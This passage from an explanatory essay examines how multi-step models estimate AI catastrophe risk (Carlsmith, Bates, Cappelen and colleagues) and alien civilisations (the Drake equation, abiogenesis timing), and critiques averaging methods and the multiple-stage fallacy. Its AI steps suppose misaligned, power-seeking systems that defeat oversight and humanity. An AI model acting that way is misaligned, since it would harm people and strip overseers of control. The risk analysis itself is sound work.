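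Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. He turned each of the 5,000 results into odds (a risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4), took their geometric mean and converted that back into a probability. Like the median, this method gives a minority of very high results much less weight than the ordinary mean does. For the two steps above, it gives 12.5%, half the true probability. The ordinary mean of Bates's 5,000 results was 9.65%, six times his headline figure.

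His own distribution shows that 1.6% cannot be the overall probability. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the draws, so the overall probability would be at least about 2.7% even if the risk were zero in all the others.

The following figures all come from the same survey, and include some that Bates calculated in response to questions from readers.

| Calculation | Type of average | Risk |
|---|---|---|
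| Ask each person for the overall risk | Geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Average the answers to each step, then multiply | Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% |
| Average the answers to each step, then multiply | Ordinary mean | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | Ordinary mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix different people's answers at random, multiply, then average | Ordinary mean | 9.65% |
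| Mix different people's answers at random, multiply, then average | Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The ordinary mean of the random mixtures, 9.65%, is almost the same as the product of the ordinary means, 9.7%, as it must be mathematically. Adding uncertainty had almost no effect on the probability of catastrophe. The fall from 18.7% to 9.65% came from switching to a different type of average.

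The difference between 17.3% and 9.65% has another cause. People who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high probabilities for others, and mixing answers from different people removes this pattern. Suppose one person gives 20% for every step and another gives 95%. Multiplying each person's answers gives risks of nearly zero and 74%, which average 37%. If we instead pick one of their answers at random for each step, the average is 3.6%.

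Whether to keep the pattern depends on its cause. If some people simply prefer high numbers, mixing the answers may do little harm. But if people disagree about something that affects several steps, such as how hard it is to control a system more capable than its makers, then a person who is right about one step is more likely to be right about the others, and mixing discards that information. Bates accepted that such correlations might be lowering his result by about half, but he considered this tolerable because the uncertainty already spanned an order of magnitude.

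### One event and many stars

Replacing single values with ranges had a large effect in SETI because Sandberg and colleagues were asking how likely the galaxy is to be empty, rather than how many civilisations to expect on average. In their example with nine unknown factors, using ranges left the mean number of civilisations at 100 but raised the chance of an empty galaxy from almost zero to 21%.

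If the expected number of civilisations in a galaxy is N, the chance that the galaxy is empty is e^(−N). This chance is very close to zero for any large N, so it hardly matters whether N is 100 or 200, but it matters a great deal whether N is 100 or 0. The probability of a single catastrophe, by contrast, depends only on the average of the possible risks. An even chance that the risk is 0 or 20% gives a probability of 10%, the same as a risk known to be 10%.

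The spread would also matter for AI if many societies were going through the transition with the same unknown odds. If 100 planets each face an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance that all of them survive is about 1 in 38,000. If the risk is instead the same on every planet but equally likely to be 0 or 20%, that chance is about one in two. The average number of catastrophes is ten in both cases. Estimates of P(doom) concern only one planet, so this part of the argument does not apply to them.

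### What Bates's distribution is good for

The main claim of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is that "means are misleading", and Bates wanted readers to look at the whole distribution rather than only the 1.6% figure. Asked why he had used the geometric mean of odds, he replied that it is a sensible default for combining forecasts. An ordinary mean barely changes if one forecast is 99.99% instead of 99%, for instance, although the forecaster is claiming to be a hundred times less likely to be wrong.

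That is a reasonable way to combine several people's answers to one question, because reducing the influence of extreme answers may improve the result if some forecasters are careless. It is a poor way to combine possible states of the world. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the world is very dangerous, reducing the influence of that possibility gives the wrong probability. Bates had already used the geometric mean to combine people's answers to each step, and multiplying those averages gives 18.7%.

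Bates's stronger defence is that the distribution can affect what people should do even when it leaves the probability unchanged. He compared it to buying a house in an area where, on average, one house in ten catches fire each year. A builder then mentions that houses wired by a certain bad electrician have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. The buyer should find out who did the wiring, because a 50% risk would justify rewiring or selling, while a 1% risk would justify doing very little. Bates wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low. He thought the most informative step to investigate was whether people could contain a system that was trying to gain power, which was also the step on which experts and others in his survey disagreed most.

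The comparison works if a discoverable fact separates the safe cases from the dangerous ones. The buyer knows there are two kinds of wiring, but Bates's low-risk and high-risk worlds come from differences between respondents, and his survey asked each respondent for only one number per step. A respondent who writes 50% may think the outcome is a matter of luck that no research could settle in advance. Another who writes 50% may think the problem is equally likely to be easy or nearly impossible, and that a few years of work would reveal which. Only the second respondent's view gives a reason to pay for the research, and the survey can't distinguish it from the first.

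The shape of the distribution also depends on a small number of answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step, at a reader's request, his preferred average rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Sandberg and colleagues had the same difficulty with published guesses about the origin of life, but they could use chemistry for a second analysis, and Bates had nothing equivalent to use.

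### Opinions as inputs

The numbers in all these equations are opinions. Carlsmith used his own, and warned that the people he talked to most about the subject were "heavily selected" for being worried about it. Cappelen and colleagues imagined people with a range of views and argued that the strongly optimistic ones were unreasonable. Bates collected opinions from a community that had formed partly around concern about AI, and he suspected that his experts gave higher figures because only people worried about AI would put in the time to become experts.

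Cappelen and colleagues say that their estimates fit well with surveys of people in the AI industry, and they describe their contribution as breaking such estimates into stages, by analogy with Fermi estimation. The surveys are also judgements about the same unobserved events, made by people who have often read the same arguments, so agreement between such sources is weak evidence.

Bates acknowledged that, strictly speaking, his headline described what people interested in AI risk believe. Even that is doubtful, because by his own account almost all of them put the risk above 1.6%. He thought that people reason badly about long chains of conditional probabilities, and his data provide some support for this. When he multiplied each person's answers, the geometric mean of the products was 2.3%, a tenth of the 23.2% they gave when he asked them directly. At least some respondents must have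 contradicted themselves, but the survey cannot show which of their answers were wrong. They may have overestimated the total, or underestimated the later steps because they found it hard to imagine that the earlier ones had really happened.

Running the simulation 5,000 times does not help with this, because it still draws on only 42 people's answers. A survey of 42,000 similar people would measure their average opinion much more precisely, but if they all shared a mistaken assumption about how AI systems behave, it would reproduce the mistake with a smaller margin of error.

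## Whether the way a question is divided fixes the answer

Surveying more people reduces only parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values in a model. These estimates also face structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model includes the right factors and combines them correctly. Carlsmith used six premises and Cappelen and colleagues used four layers of protection, but they could have used three or twelve. They could also have listed what must go right for humanity to survive. These choices don't change the world, so they shouldn't change the answer, but in practice they can change it a great deal.

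### Why longer lists give smaller products

Adding a step to a conjunctive model can lower the result but never raise it. The table shows the product when someone gives every step the same probability.

| Number of steps | 50% each | 80% each | 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 73% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 53% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 7% | 28% |

The multiplication is correct. If an event has a 50% chance and someone divides the route to it into six equally likely steps, each step must have a probability of about 89%, given the ones before it. With twelve steps, each must have about 94%. The estimate comes out too low when people keep assigning moderate probabilities as the list gets longer.

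Adding safeguards to a list lowers the estimated risk in the same way if all of them must fail before anything terrible happens. Cappelen and colleagues' four layers give a risk of 6.25%, and a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would cut it to 3.1%. The estimate would fall even if the fifth layer were just part of the fourth under a new name.

In a disjunctive model, any one of several routes is enough to produce the outcome, so adding routes raises its probability. If there are six independent routes to catastrophe and each has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.5^6, or 98.4%. So a person who answers 50% to every question will put the risk at 1.6% in a model where catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and at 98.4% in a model where survival requires six things to go right.

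*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how listing many ways an event could happen can inflate its estimated probability. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to a disaster, each with a 1% chance, so the total is 10%. Someone reluctant to assign any probability below 5% will put each route at 5% and get a total of 50%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

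The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a Facebook post in early 2016, Yudkowsky criticised a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver had listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

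Yudkowsky described three mistakes that people make with such lists:

- They don't raise the later probabilities enough to reflect the assumption that all the earlier stages have happened.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome, so that some of the listed stages are not really necessary.
- They avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%, which means that a long enough list will make anything look unlikely.

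The hardest mistake to avoid is estimating the chance of passing each stage without accounting for the stages already passed. Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate facing six stages is equally likely to be weak, with a 20% chance of passing each stage, or strong, with an 80% chance. The chance of passing the first stage is 50%. But a candidate who passes it is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second is 68%, and by the fifth it is about 80%. The chance of passing all six is 13%, about eight times the 1.6% the forecaster would get by using 50% for every stage.

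Silver's forecast is only one case, though, and things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that a low initial probability might have been reasonable. Traders in the markets also knew Trump's margins and the later polls, not just that he had passed four stages.

Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death so they can be revived later, would work. He called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Jeff Kaufman, who had made it, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) that each probability was conditional on the earlier ones, as he had explained in a footnote that Yudkowsky might have missed. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter. But he admitted that his first version had so many categories for unspecified problems that together they gave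 a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman defended the method more generally by noting that businesses use it to predict how many people will become customers. If 10% of a website's visitors click on a product and 5% of those buy it, then 0.5% of visitors buy. A commenter quoted under Yudkowsky's post recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. These are good reasons not to call multiplying stages a fallacy. But a business can count how many people get through each step, and tournament forecasters learn how accurate their forecasts were, while people estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe have neither kind of feedback.

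Saying that the numbers are conditional may not be enough. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog recently put the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%, using five stages:

- People build superintelligent agents (90%).
- Ordinary training fails to align them (30%).
- More sophisticated methods fail too (30%).
- People don't shut the project down after a near miss (40%).
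- The AI is able to defeat humanity (80%).

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had avoided it by conditioning on the earlier stages.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, thought he had fallen into it anyway, partly because he justified his figures by taking an "outside view" of each step. Harms illustrated the danger with a list that errs in the other direction. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI each year for a hundred years, starting in 2026, and someone who knows nothing about a year like 2093 gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each one. The chance of destruction over the century comes to 63%. But people who had already lived alongside such systems for 67 years would have good evidence that the systems were safe, so the figure for 2093 should be well above 99%.

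This shows how conditioning can go wrong, but not that it went wrong in the blogger's estimate. To show that, Harms has to argue that particular figures are too low, which he tries to do in most of his essay. Raising the three middle figures to 50%, 50% and 60% would increase the estimated risk to about 11%, four times the original.

### What has to go right

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, made the same charge against Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He noted that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will get about 1 in 64 from six steps and 1 in 8 from three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format. The 5% is weak evidence of this, because the two figures differ by a factor of eight and many honest estimates would fall between them. Carlsmith's probabilities for the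 individual steps also ranged from 40% to 95%, and he gave reasons for most of them.

Soares then tested himself. He had put the risk at 77% using a three-step version of the argument. He guessed that the six-step version would give him a lower figure, quickly wrote down six numbers, and got 69%. So the longer list made a difference even though he was watching for the effect, but eight percentage points is small compared with his disagreement with Carlsmith. Most of that disagreement came from their different beliefs about AI. Soares thought, for example, that an AI system capable of a trillion dollars of damage would probably be capable of killing everyone, so there would be few warnings.

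Soares's more important objection was that Carlsmith had set up his list so that catastrophe requires everything on it to happen. Carlsmith had also published a "positive" version of his argument, but it has the same structure, because humanity survives if any one of the premises is false. Soares offered a list in which survival requires every condition to hold. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that is serious about the problem and competent to deal with it. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these were not his own numbers and were only meant to illustrate how such an argument would feel.

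Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held, since a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. Allowing for this raises the estimate a good deal. If humanity survives whenever all three conditions hold, and has a 20% chance of surviving otherwise, its overall chance is 38%.

He also argued that some claims really are more conjunctive than others. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should divide the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. In other cases the parts have a common cause, and Carlsmith thought a good argument should make that cause a premise. In Silver's forecast, the premise might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

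Soares has accepted that the things humanity needs to get right are correlated too, because a society that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He concluded that adding problems to the list cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. If there is a 10% chance that people will be competent enough to meet every requirement, the chance of survival is at least 10%, however long the list is. The same reasoning applies to estimates of the risk. If there is a 10% chance that AI is so hard to control that all of Carlsmith's premises hold, then no subdivision of those premises should give an answer below 10%.

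### Grossi's changes to the four layers

Grossi thought 6.25% was too low because much of the oversight would depend on aligned AI. To get a new figure, he divided oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that do not, and treated the two as equally likely to be the ones that work. Once alignment has failed, only the second kind is left, so he cut the chance that oversight works from 50% to 25%:

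0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

He then added a third kind of oversight, a ban on research into powerful AI. A ban is the second layer, the cultural plateau, and it too has failed by this point. That leaves one kind of method out of three, so its chance is 50% divided by three, or about 17%, and the risk rises to 10.4%.

The first change, from 6.25 to 9.375, is an increase of 50%, though Grossi called it roughly 33%. He may have divided the difference by the new figure instead of the old one.

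Grossi's starting point is a bigger problem. Cappelen and colleagues defined each layer's 50% as its chance of working if the earlier layers fail, and Grossi quotes them saying so. In 200 worlds where both plateaus and alignment have failed, their 50% means that oversight saves 100. Aligned AI can't have saved any of those 100, because none of them has it, so there is nothing to subtract. Grossi's correction counts the failure of alignment twice, and his second correction does the same with the failure of the ban.

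He has a fair point about how people choose such numbers. Someone might think about oversight in general, picture AI systems monitoring one another, and write down 50%, forgetting that alignment has already failed. That person should write a lower number. This is a reason to check the 50%, but it does not show that a person with no information should believe 9.4% or 10.4%.

Grossi's treatment of unknown safeguards is stronger. He considered adding a fifth layer for the unlisted ways of surviving that Dung also raised. If that layer also has a 50% chance of working, the risk halves to 3.125%. But if it consists of four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.39%. Even when every probability is set at 50%, the result depends on whether the unknown safeguards are counted as one or as four. Grossi concluded that there is no sensible basis for giving the extra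 layer a number or even a range, and that the same is probably true of the overall risk.

He also pointed out that an attempt to build one layer might weaken another. Suppose governments restrict AI research in response to an accident and funding disappears, but someone eventually builds a very powerful system anyway, mostly by having AI improve itself. The people trying to oversee it would have outdated methods. The model of Cappelen and colleagues has a single entry for a world without a successful ban, whether or not governments tried to impose one, so it cannot represent this effect without another branch.

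### Adding time to Carlsmith's model

Bates, whose first essay gave the 1.6% estimate, complained in a second that people who model AI risk argue at length about the numbers but rarely about the structure of the model. To show that structure matters, he kept Carlsmith's steps but added dates.

Carlsmith's model estimates the probability that every step towards catastrophe will happen. Bates compared this to asking whether a hurdler will finish a race, when the important question is who finishes first. He considered two outcomes that could come before an AI catastrophe. One was an unrelated disaster, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government. The other was a complete solution to the alignment problem, after which AI systems could no longer escape human control.

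Bates took the dates from a survey of people interested in AI risk. The median answers put catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so in a model that used only the medians, the solution would always arrive too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first. Bates simulated the race thousands of times with dates from individual answers, leaving the probability of each step at its average. The estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

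Bates kept the same step probabilities so that only the structure could explain the change. Even so, 6.7% is not clearly a better estimate. He added only events that could prevent or pre-empt an AI catastrophe, so the estimated risk was bound to fall. Some respondents may also have considered whether researchers would solve alignment in time when they estimated the chance of each step. If so, Bates counted that possibility twice, much as Grossi counted the failure of alignment twice. Part of the reduction also came from worlds in which some other disaster happened first, and people in those worlds are no safer.

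Because Bates's model includes dates, it can be used to answer questions that Carlsmith's cannot. In Bates's simulation, inventing advanced AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to work on alignment. Bates did not think his model was better for every purpose. For example, it requires the assumptions that someone solves alignment all at once and that time is the main obstacle, while Carlsmith's simpler model requires neither.

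### Correlated factors and settlement in SETI

The Drake equation is open to the same manipulation. Suppose an astronomer thinks intelligence evolves on half of all living planets and sets fi at 0.5. If a biologist then divides that factor into five evolutionary steps and the astronomer gives each step 0.5, fi falls to 0.03 and N becomes 16 times smaller. Gertz did the opposite and merged nearly all the factors into one.

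Users of the equation usually treat the factors as independent, and this can affect even the direction in which evidence points. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, asked whether finding simple life on another planet would be bad news for humanity. They considered three probabilities for a suitable planet:

- r, the chance that life appears
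- s, the chance that this life leads to a civilisation like ours
- q, the chance that such a civilisation becomes advanced enough for astronomers everywhere in the observable universe to notice it

There may be around 10^22 suitable planets, yet nobody has noticed a civilisation much more advanced than ours. The product of three factors is therefore probably tiny: r, the chance that life starts on such a planet; s, the chance that it then reaches our level; and q, the chance that it then becomes that advanced. If astronomers found microbes elsewhere, r would be unlikely to be the tiny factor, and s or q would be more likely to be. A small q would mean that civilisations like ours seldom get much further. Verendel and Häggström confirmed this reasoning for two priors in which the three factors are independent.

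They then tried a prior in which r, s and q are always equal, since some universes may be favourable to complexity at every level and others unfavourable. Finding microbes would then suggest that ours is one of the more favourable universes, which raises the expected value of q. Whether the discovery is good or bad news therefore depends on how the factors are assumed to be related.

The good news is only relative, however, because q would still be very small. If the three factors are equal and their product is at most about 10^-22, each is at most about one in 20 million. With 10^22 planets, finding microbes would raise the expected q from about two in ten billion to about two in a hundred million. Verendel and Häggström call this prior too extreme to be a very good choice, but show that a less rigid version can give the same qualitative result.

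The equation also leaves out settlement. In the 1980s the astronomer and novelist David Brin extended it to cover civilisations that spread to other stars, which can greatly change the answer. Suppose the seven factors multiply to 0.01, so that a galaxy like ours usually has no civilisation. If one civilisation in ten settles 100,000 other stars, and the settlements last as long as their founders would have, the average number of inhabited systems per galaxy rises from 0.01 to about 100. Most galaxies are still empty, but about one in a thousand has 100,000 inhabited systems, and these galaxies account for nearly all of the average.

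### Frank and Sullivan's threshold

In *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species* (2015), the astronomers Frank and Sullivan asked how many technological species have ever existed in the observable universe, instead of how many exist now in our galaxy. This let them drop L, since a species that died out five billion years ago counts as much as a living one. The answer is then the number of planets in habitable zones, where water could be liquid, multiplied by the chance that such a planet ever produces a technological species.

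Astronomers can estimate the number of planets, but nobody knows the chance that a technological species arises on any one of them. Frank and Sullivan therefore calculated how small that chance would have to be for humanity to be the only technological species there has ever been, and got about 2.5 × 10^-24 per planet. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) explains that if the chance were that low, a technological species would appear in only one of 100 reruns of the universe's history. The calculation implies about 4 × 10^21 planets, since that number multiplied by 2.5 × 10^-24 is 0.01.

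This is a threshold, not an estimate, because it depends only on the number of planets. Suppose ten million people each buy a lottery ticket. If each ticket has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, there will probably be no winner. Anyone can work that out from the number of tickets, without knowing the actual odds.

Frank and Sullivan go further in their abstract, writing that humanity is not the only technological species as long as the chance of one developing on a habitable-zone planet is larger than about 10^-24. That is too strong. If the chance is 10^-23, the expected number of other technological species in the history of the universe is 0.04, and we are probably the only one. The expected number reaches 1 only when the chance is about 2.5 × 10^-22.

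A long series of chemical accidents could easily have a probability as low as 10^-22, though the argument gets much of its appeal from how absurdly pessimistic that figure may sound. The distribution that Sandberg and colleagues chose for fl, the factor for life, gives about a 32% probability that fl is below Frank and Sullivan's threshold, even before allowing for intelligence and technology. Dismissing such values as incredible requires a reason from chemistry or biology, because the number of planets does not provide one.

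*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* treats 2.5 × 10^-24 as a lower limit at 99% confidence. The argument is that if the true chance were any lower, it would be surprising for the universe to contain even one technological species, and it contains us. Whether our existence can count as evidence in this way is disputed. Verendel and Häggström leave it out of their calculation because observers will always find that they have evolved, however unlikely that was, but they acknowledge that the question is not settled.

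Dropping L also makes the result much less relevant to SETI, since nobody can pick up a signal from a species that stopped transmitting long ago. The 2026 paper therefore works out a separate limit for active civilisations, which depends on L, the factor nobody can measure. If technological species appear at a steady rate over ten billion years and each stays active for 10,000 years, only one in a million of them is active at any one time. The threshold for finding even one active civilisation in the observable universe is then about a million times higher.

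### Checking an estimate against its structure

The most direct way to test how much an estimate depends on its model's structure is to rebuild the model with a different structure and compare the results. Lumina did this with the model of how life starts, and the two versions gave a 48% and an 84% chance that N is below 1. Either figure alone would not have shown readers how much it depended on the way Lumina divided the process.

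Comparing two ways of dividing a question is informative only if the second result is free to differ from the first. Carlsmith's shorter version of his argument has three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and gives nearly the same 5% as the six-premise version. But he had tried to make his numbers consistent across the versions, so their agreement doesn't show that the format had no effect. A survey could test this by randomly giving half of its respondents three steps and the other half six. The two groups should give about the same average risk if the number of steps has no effect, and if the six-step group's average is much lower, the length of the list is probably the reason. Kaufman asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, and such a survey would be more useful than further argument about the Trump example.

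An estimator can run some checks alone. One is to split a step in two and see whether the product changes. Another is to describe in a few sentences a world in which the first five steps have happened before estimating the probability of the sixth. It also helps to give a separate probability to routes to the outcome that the listed steps leave out. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for these. Soares thought they mattered more, and the separate figure at least lets a reader see what the two disagree about.

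If several steps have a common cause, the estimator should calculate the risk separately for each state of that cause and then average the results. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Averaging these chances first gives 60% per step and a 4.7% risk that all six happen, close to Carlsmith's figure. Calculating the two cases separately gives risks of 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%.

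## Whether the unknown factors can be measured

Rearranging a model's steps can remove some mistakes, but it cannot supply missing values. In 1961 Drake had a rough figure for only one of his seven factors, the rate of star formation. Astronomers have since found figures for two more. The table compares the usually quoted 1961 guesses with current knowledge. The figures in its first three rows come from Gertz.

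| Factor | "1961" guess | Now |
|---|---|---|
| R* (stars per year) | 1 | About 1 Sun-like star, or nearly 10 stars of all kinds |
| fp | 0.2 to 0.5 | Close to 1 |
| ne | 1 to 5 | Roughly 0.2 to 2, counting only rocky planets at a suitable distance from Sun-like stars |
| fl | 1 | No measurement |
| fi | 1 | No measurement |
| fc | 0.1 to 0.2 | No measurement |
| L (years) | 1,000 to 100 million | No measurement, since the only known case has not ended |

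### How astronomers counted the planets

Two main lines of evidence support an estimate of fp, the fraction of stars with planets, close to 1. Images of newly forming stars always show discs of material around them, from which planets presumably form. The other evidence comes from the Kepler space telescope, which watched more than 150,000 stars for four years, looking for the slight dimming when a planet crosses in front of its star.

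Kepler could detect only a small share of the planets orbiting the stars it observed. A planet the size of the Earth blocks less than one ten-thousandth of the light from a star like the Sun, and it crosses in front of the star only if we see its orbit almost exactly edge-on. For an orbit the size of the Earth's, the chance of that is about one in 200. So for each such planet Kepler found, astronomers infer about 200 that it could not have found. They then add an allowance for planets that crossed their stars but dimmed them too slightly or too few times for Kepler to detect.

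That allowance is hard to estimate for planets in the habitable zone, where water could be liquid, because a planet with a year-long orbit passes in front of its star only about four times in four years. Bryson and colleagues, whose results Gertz reports, therefore did the calculation under two extreme assumptions about how many long-orbit planets Kepler had missed. They also used a narrow and a wide definition of the habitable zone. The table gives their estimates of the number of rocky habitable-zone planets per Sun-like star, with 68% ranges in brackets.

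| Habitable zone | If Kepler missed fewer | If Kepler missed more |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.37 (0.16 to 0.85) | 0.60 (0.24 to 1.50) |
| Wide | 0.58 (0.25 to 1.31) | 0.88 (0.37 to 2.16) |

The highest of these figures is about 13 times the lowest. That is a wide range for a quantity astronomers describe as measured, but in 1961 they had no data on it.

Gertz converts the results into about 300 million such planets in the galaxy. That looks like a cautious minimum, since Bertolami counts 7.5 billion Sun-like stars, which would have 2.8 billion such planets at 0.37 per star.

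Kepler measured the sizes and orbits of planets, which is not enough to show whether they could support life. The Moon is in the Sun's habitable zone and is lifeless. The early Earth was outside the habitable zone as astronomers usually calculate it, because the young Sun gave out only 70 to 75% as much light as it does now. Life began here anyway, probably thanks to greenhouse gases. Bryson and colleagues also left out moons, some of which have oceans under their ice. The true value of ne could therefore be well above or below the figures in the table.

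All this work has hardly narrowed the range of possible values for N. When independent uncertain factors are multiplied, the spread of the product, in orders of magnitude, is the square root of the sum of the squares of their spreads. If fl has a spread of 50 orders of magnitude, as Sandberg and colleagues assumed, and ne has a spread of one, their product has a spread of 50.01. Measuring ne perfectly would reduce that to 50.

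### One planet, and a biased one

Kipping and Lewis describe the last four factors in the equation as wholly unknown. Earth is the only planet where anyone has found life, and people were bound to find it here, however rarely it starts. Its presence on Earth therefore cannot be used to work out how likely life is to start on other planets.

Generalising from the solar system is sometimes safe, and Kipping and Lewis give one example where it is and one where it isn't. Before astronomers had looked closely at any other planet, they could not have safely inferred from the Earth that most planets have liquid water on the surface, because we needed that water in order to exist. Most planets don't have it. Neptune and Uranus, however, seem to have had little influence on the Earth's development, so the same objection did not apply to guessing that planets like them are common, and surveys have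 since found that they are.

Billions of species have lived on Earth, but they provide less evidence than their number suggests about fi, the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that fi must be tiny because only one of those species developed advanced intelligence. Others reply that intelligence looks almost inevitable because life has grown more complex over time. Both arguments rely on the history of one planet, and no one could study that history unless it had produced at least one intelligent species.

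### Life's early start

The date when life began might be more informative than the fact that it began. The oldest fossils on Earth are 3.7 billion years old, and the oceans formed about 4.4 billion years ago. Since life appeared within 700 million years, many people have concluded that it starts easily.

Spiegel and Turner (2011) worked out how strong this argument is in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*. They assumed that once a planet becomes habitable, life starts at random at some constant rate. If the rate is very high, life will almost certainly appear early, whereas if it is very low, life will probably never appear, and where it does, it could appear at any time in the period available.

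That period ends at the last date that would still have left time for intelligent observers to evolve, and on Earth their evolution took nearly four billion years. Spiegel and Turner showed that an early start favours a high rate over a low one by a ratio of roughly:

R = Δt2 / Δt1

Δt1 is the time life took to appear, and Δt2 is the period in which it had to appear. If life took 200 million years and had three billion available, the ratio Δt2/Δt1 is 15. But if evolution needs at least 3.1 billion years and life took 800 million, only 900 million were available, so the ratio is 1.1 and the early start is almost worthless as evidence. Spiegel and Turner could get a ratio as high as 300 only by assuming that life appeared within ten million years, for which there is no direct evidence.

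The ratio is also the same for every very low rate. Given that observers exist, an early start is as likely if life arises on one planet in 10^30 as if it arises on one in a thousand. An early start can therefore be evidence against the low rates as a group, but not evidence for one low rate over another.

Spiegel and Turner found that the answer depends mostly on the choice of prior. With three billion years available, they tried a prior that gave equal weight to each order of magnitude, from one start per trillion years to one per million years. Life's early start on Earth then reduced the probability that the rate was below one per billion years from 50% to about 12%. Before they used any evidence, treating all rates as equally likely made them nearly certain that the rate was high, while treating all average waiting times as equally likely made them nearly certain that it was low. The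 evidence hardly changed either result.

In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, David Kipping tried to reduce this dependence by asking only whether life starts quickly or slowly compared with the Earth's habitable lifetime. Along with the rate at which life starts, he estimated the speed of evolution, for which Spiegel and Turner had tried a few fixed values. For the Earth's dates, his formula for the minimum odds in favour of a fast start simplifies to T / 2t, where T is the habitable lifetime (about 5.3 billion years) and t is the time before the first evidence of life.

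The odds in favor of rapid abiogenesis have risen as researchers have found evidence of earlier life. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) gives three values for these odds.

| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | Minimum odds of fast over slow |
|---|---|---|
| Fossils in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon isotopes in a mineral grain | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
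| The last common ancestor of everything now alive | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

Statisticians conventionally call odds above 10 to 1 "strong evidence". Kipping showed that the last figure stays at or above this threshold however long the Earth remains habitable, and even if a forgotten civilisation arose here 535 million years ago. It is more sensitive to the age of the common ancestor, which biologists inferred from duplicated genes and fossils. The 95% range for that age extends down to 4.09 billion years, and an age that low would reduce the odds to about 8 to 1. Kipping warns that this age estimate is recent and may not hold up.

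Odds of 13 to 1 raise an even chance to 93%. Sandberg and colleagues gave roughly even odds to life starting almost everywhere and almost nowhere. If other habitable planets are like the early Earth, their 52% chance that N is below 1 would fall to around 16%. But someone who began by thinking a slow start a thousand times more likely than a quick one would still think it about 77 times more likely. Kipping adds that planets with conditions like the Earth's may be very rare, so life could start quickly on them and still be uncommon.

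*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) rejects the correction for observers altogether. It argues that life on Earth is old evidence, so its probability should be judged from the time before life began, when the Earth was a typical lifeless planet. With equal priors, this gives a probability above 91% that life starts quickly. But the Earth was typical then only in the way a winning lottery ticket is typical before the draw, and we are examining this planet, out of all those that were once lifeless, because life began on it.

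Some of the disagreement over life's early start on Earth may be about which facts to treat as data and which as background. Brewer and colleagues found that two formulas for the early start that look different are fully compatible and differ only in this choice.

### A second origin of life

Finding life that started independently of ours would be far more informative, because our existence does not depend on it. Spiegel and Turner concluded that a single case, whether here, elsewhere in the solar system or around another star, would be much stronger evidence than life's early start on Earth.

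If biologists examined one other suitable planet and found life there, the discovery would be much stronger evidence than life's early start on Earth. It would favour the claim that life starts on half of all suitable planets over the claim that it starts on one in a billion by 500 million to one. The lower the proposed fraction, the more heavily the discovery would count against it, which is not true of the early start.

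Finding life on another planet would help measure fl only if that life were unrelated to ours. Meteorites have carried rock from Mars to the Earth, so Martian microbes with DNA like ours might be our distant relatives. Even a second origin of life would leave fi, fc and L unknown. Finding no life on one planet would reveal very little about fl, since that is the likely result whether fl is 0.1 or 10^-30.

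### Seager's equation

In 2013 Sara Seager, an astronomer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed an equation in Drake's form for something telescopes might find sooner than a signal. It estimates the number of planets on which a particular survey will detect gases produced by life:

N = N* × FQ × FHZ × FO × FL × FS

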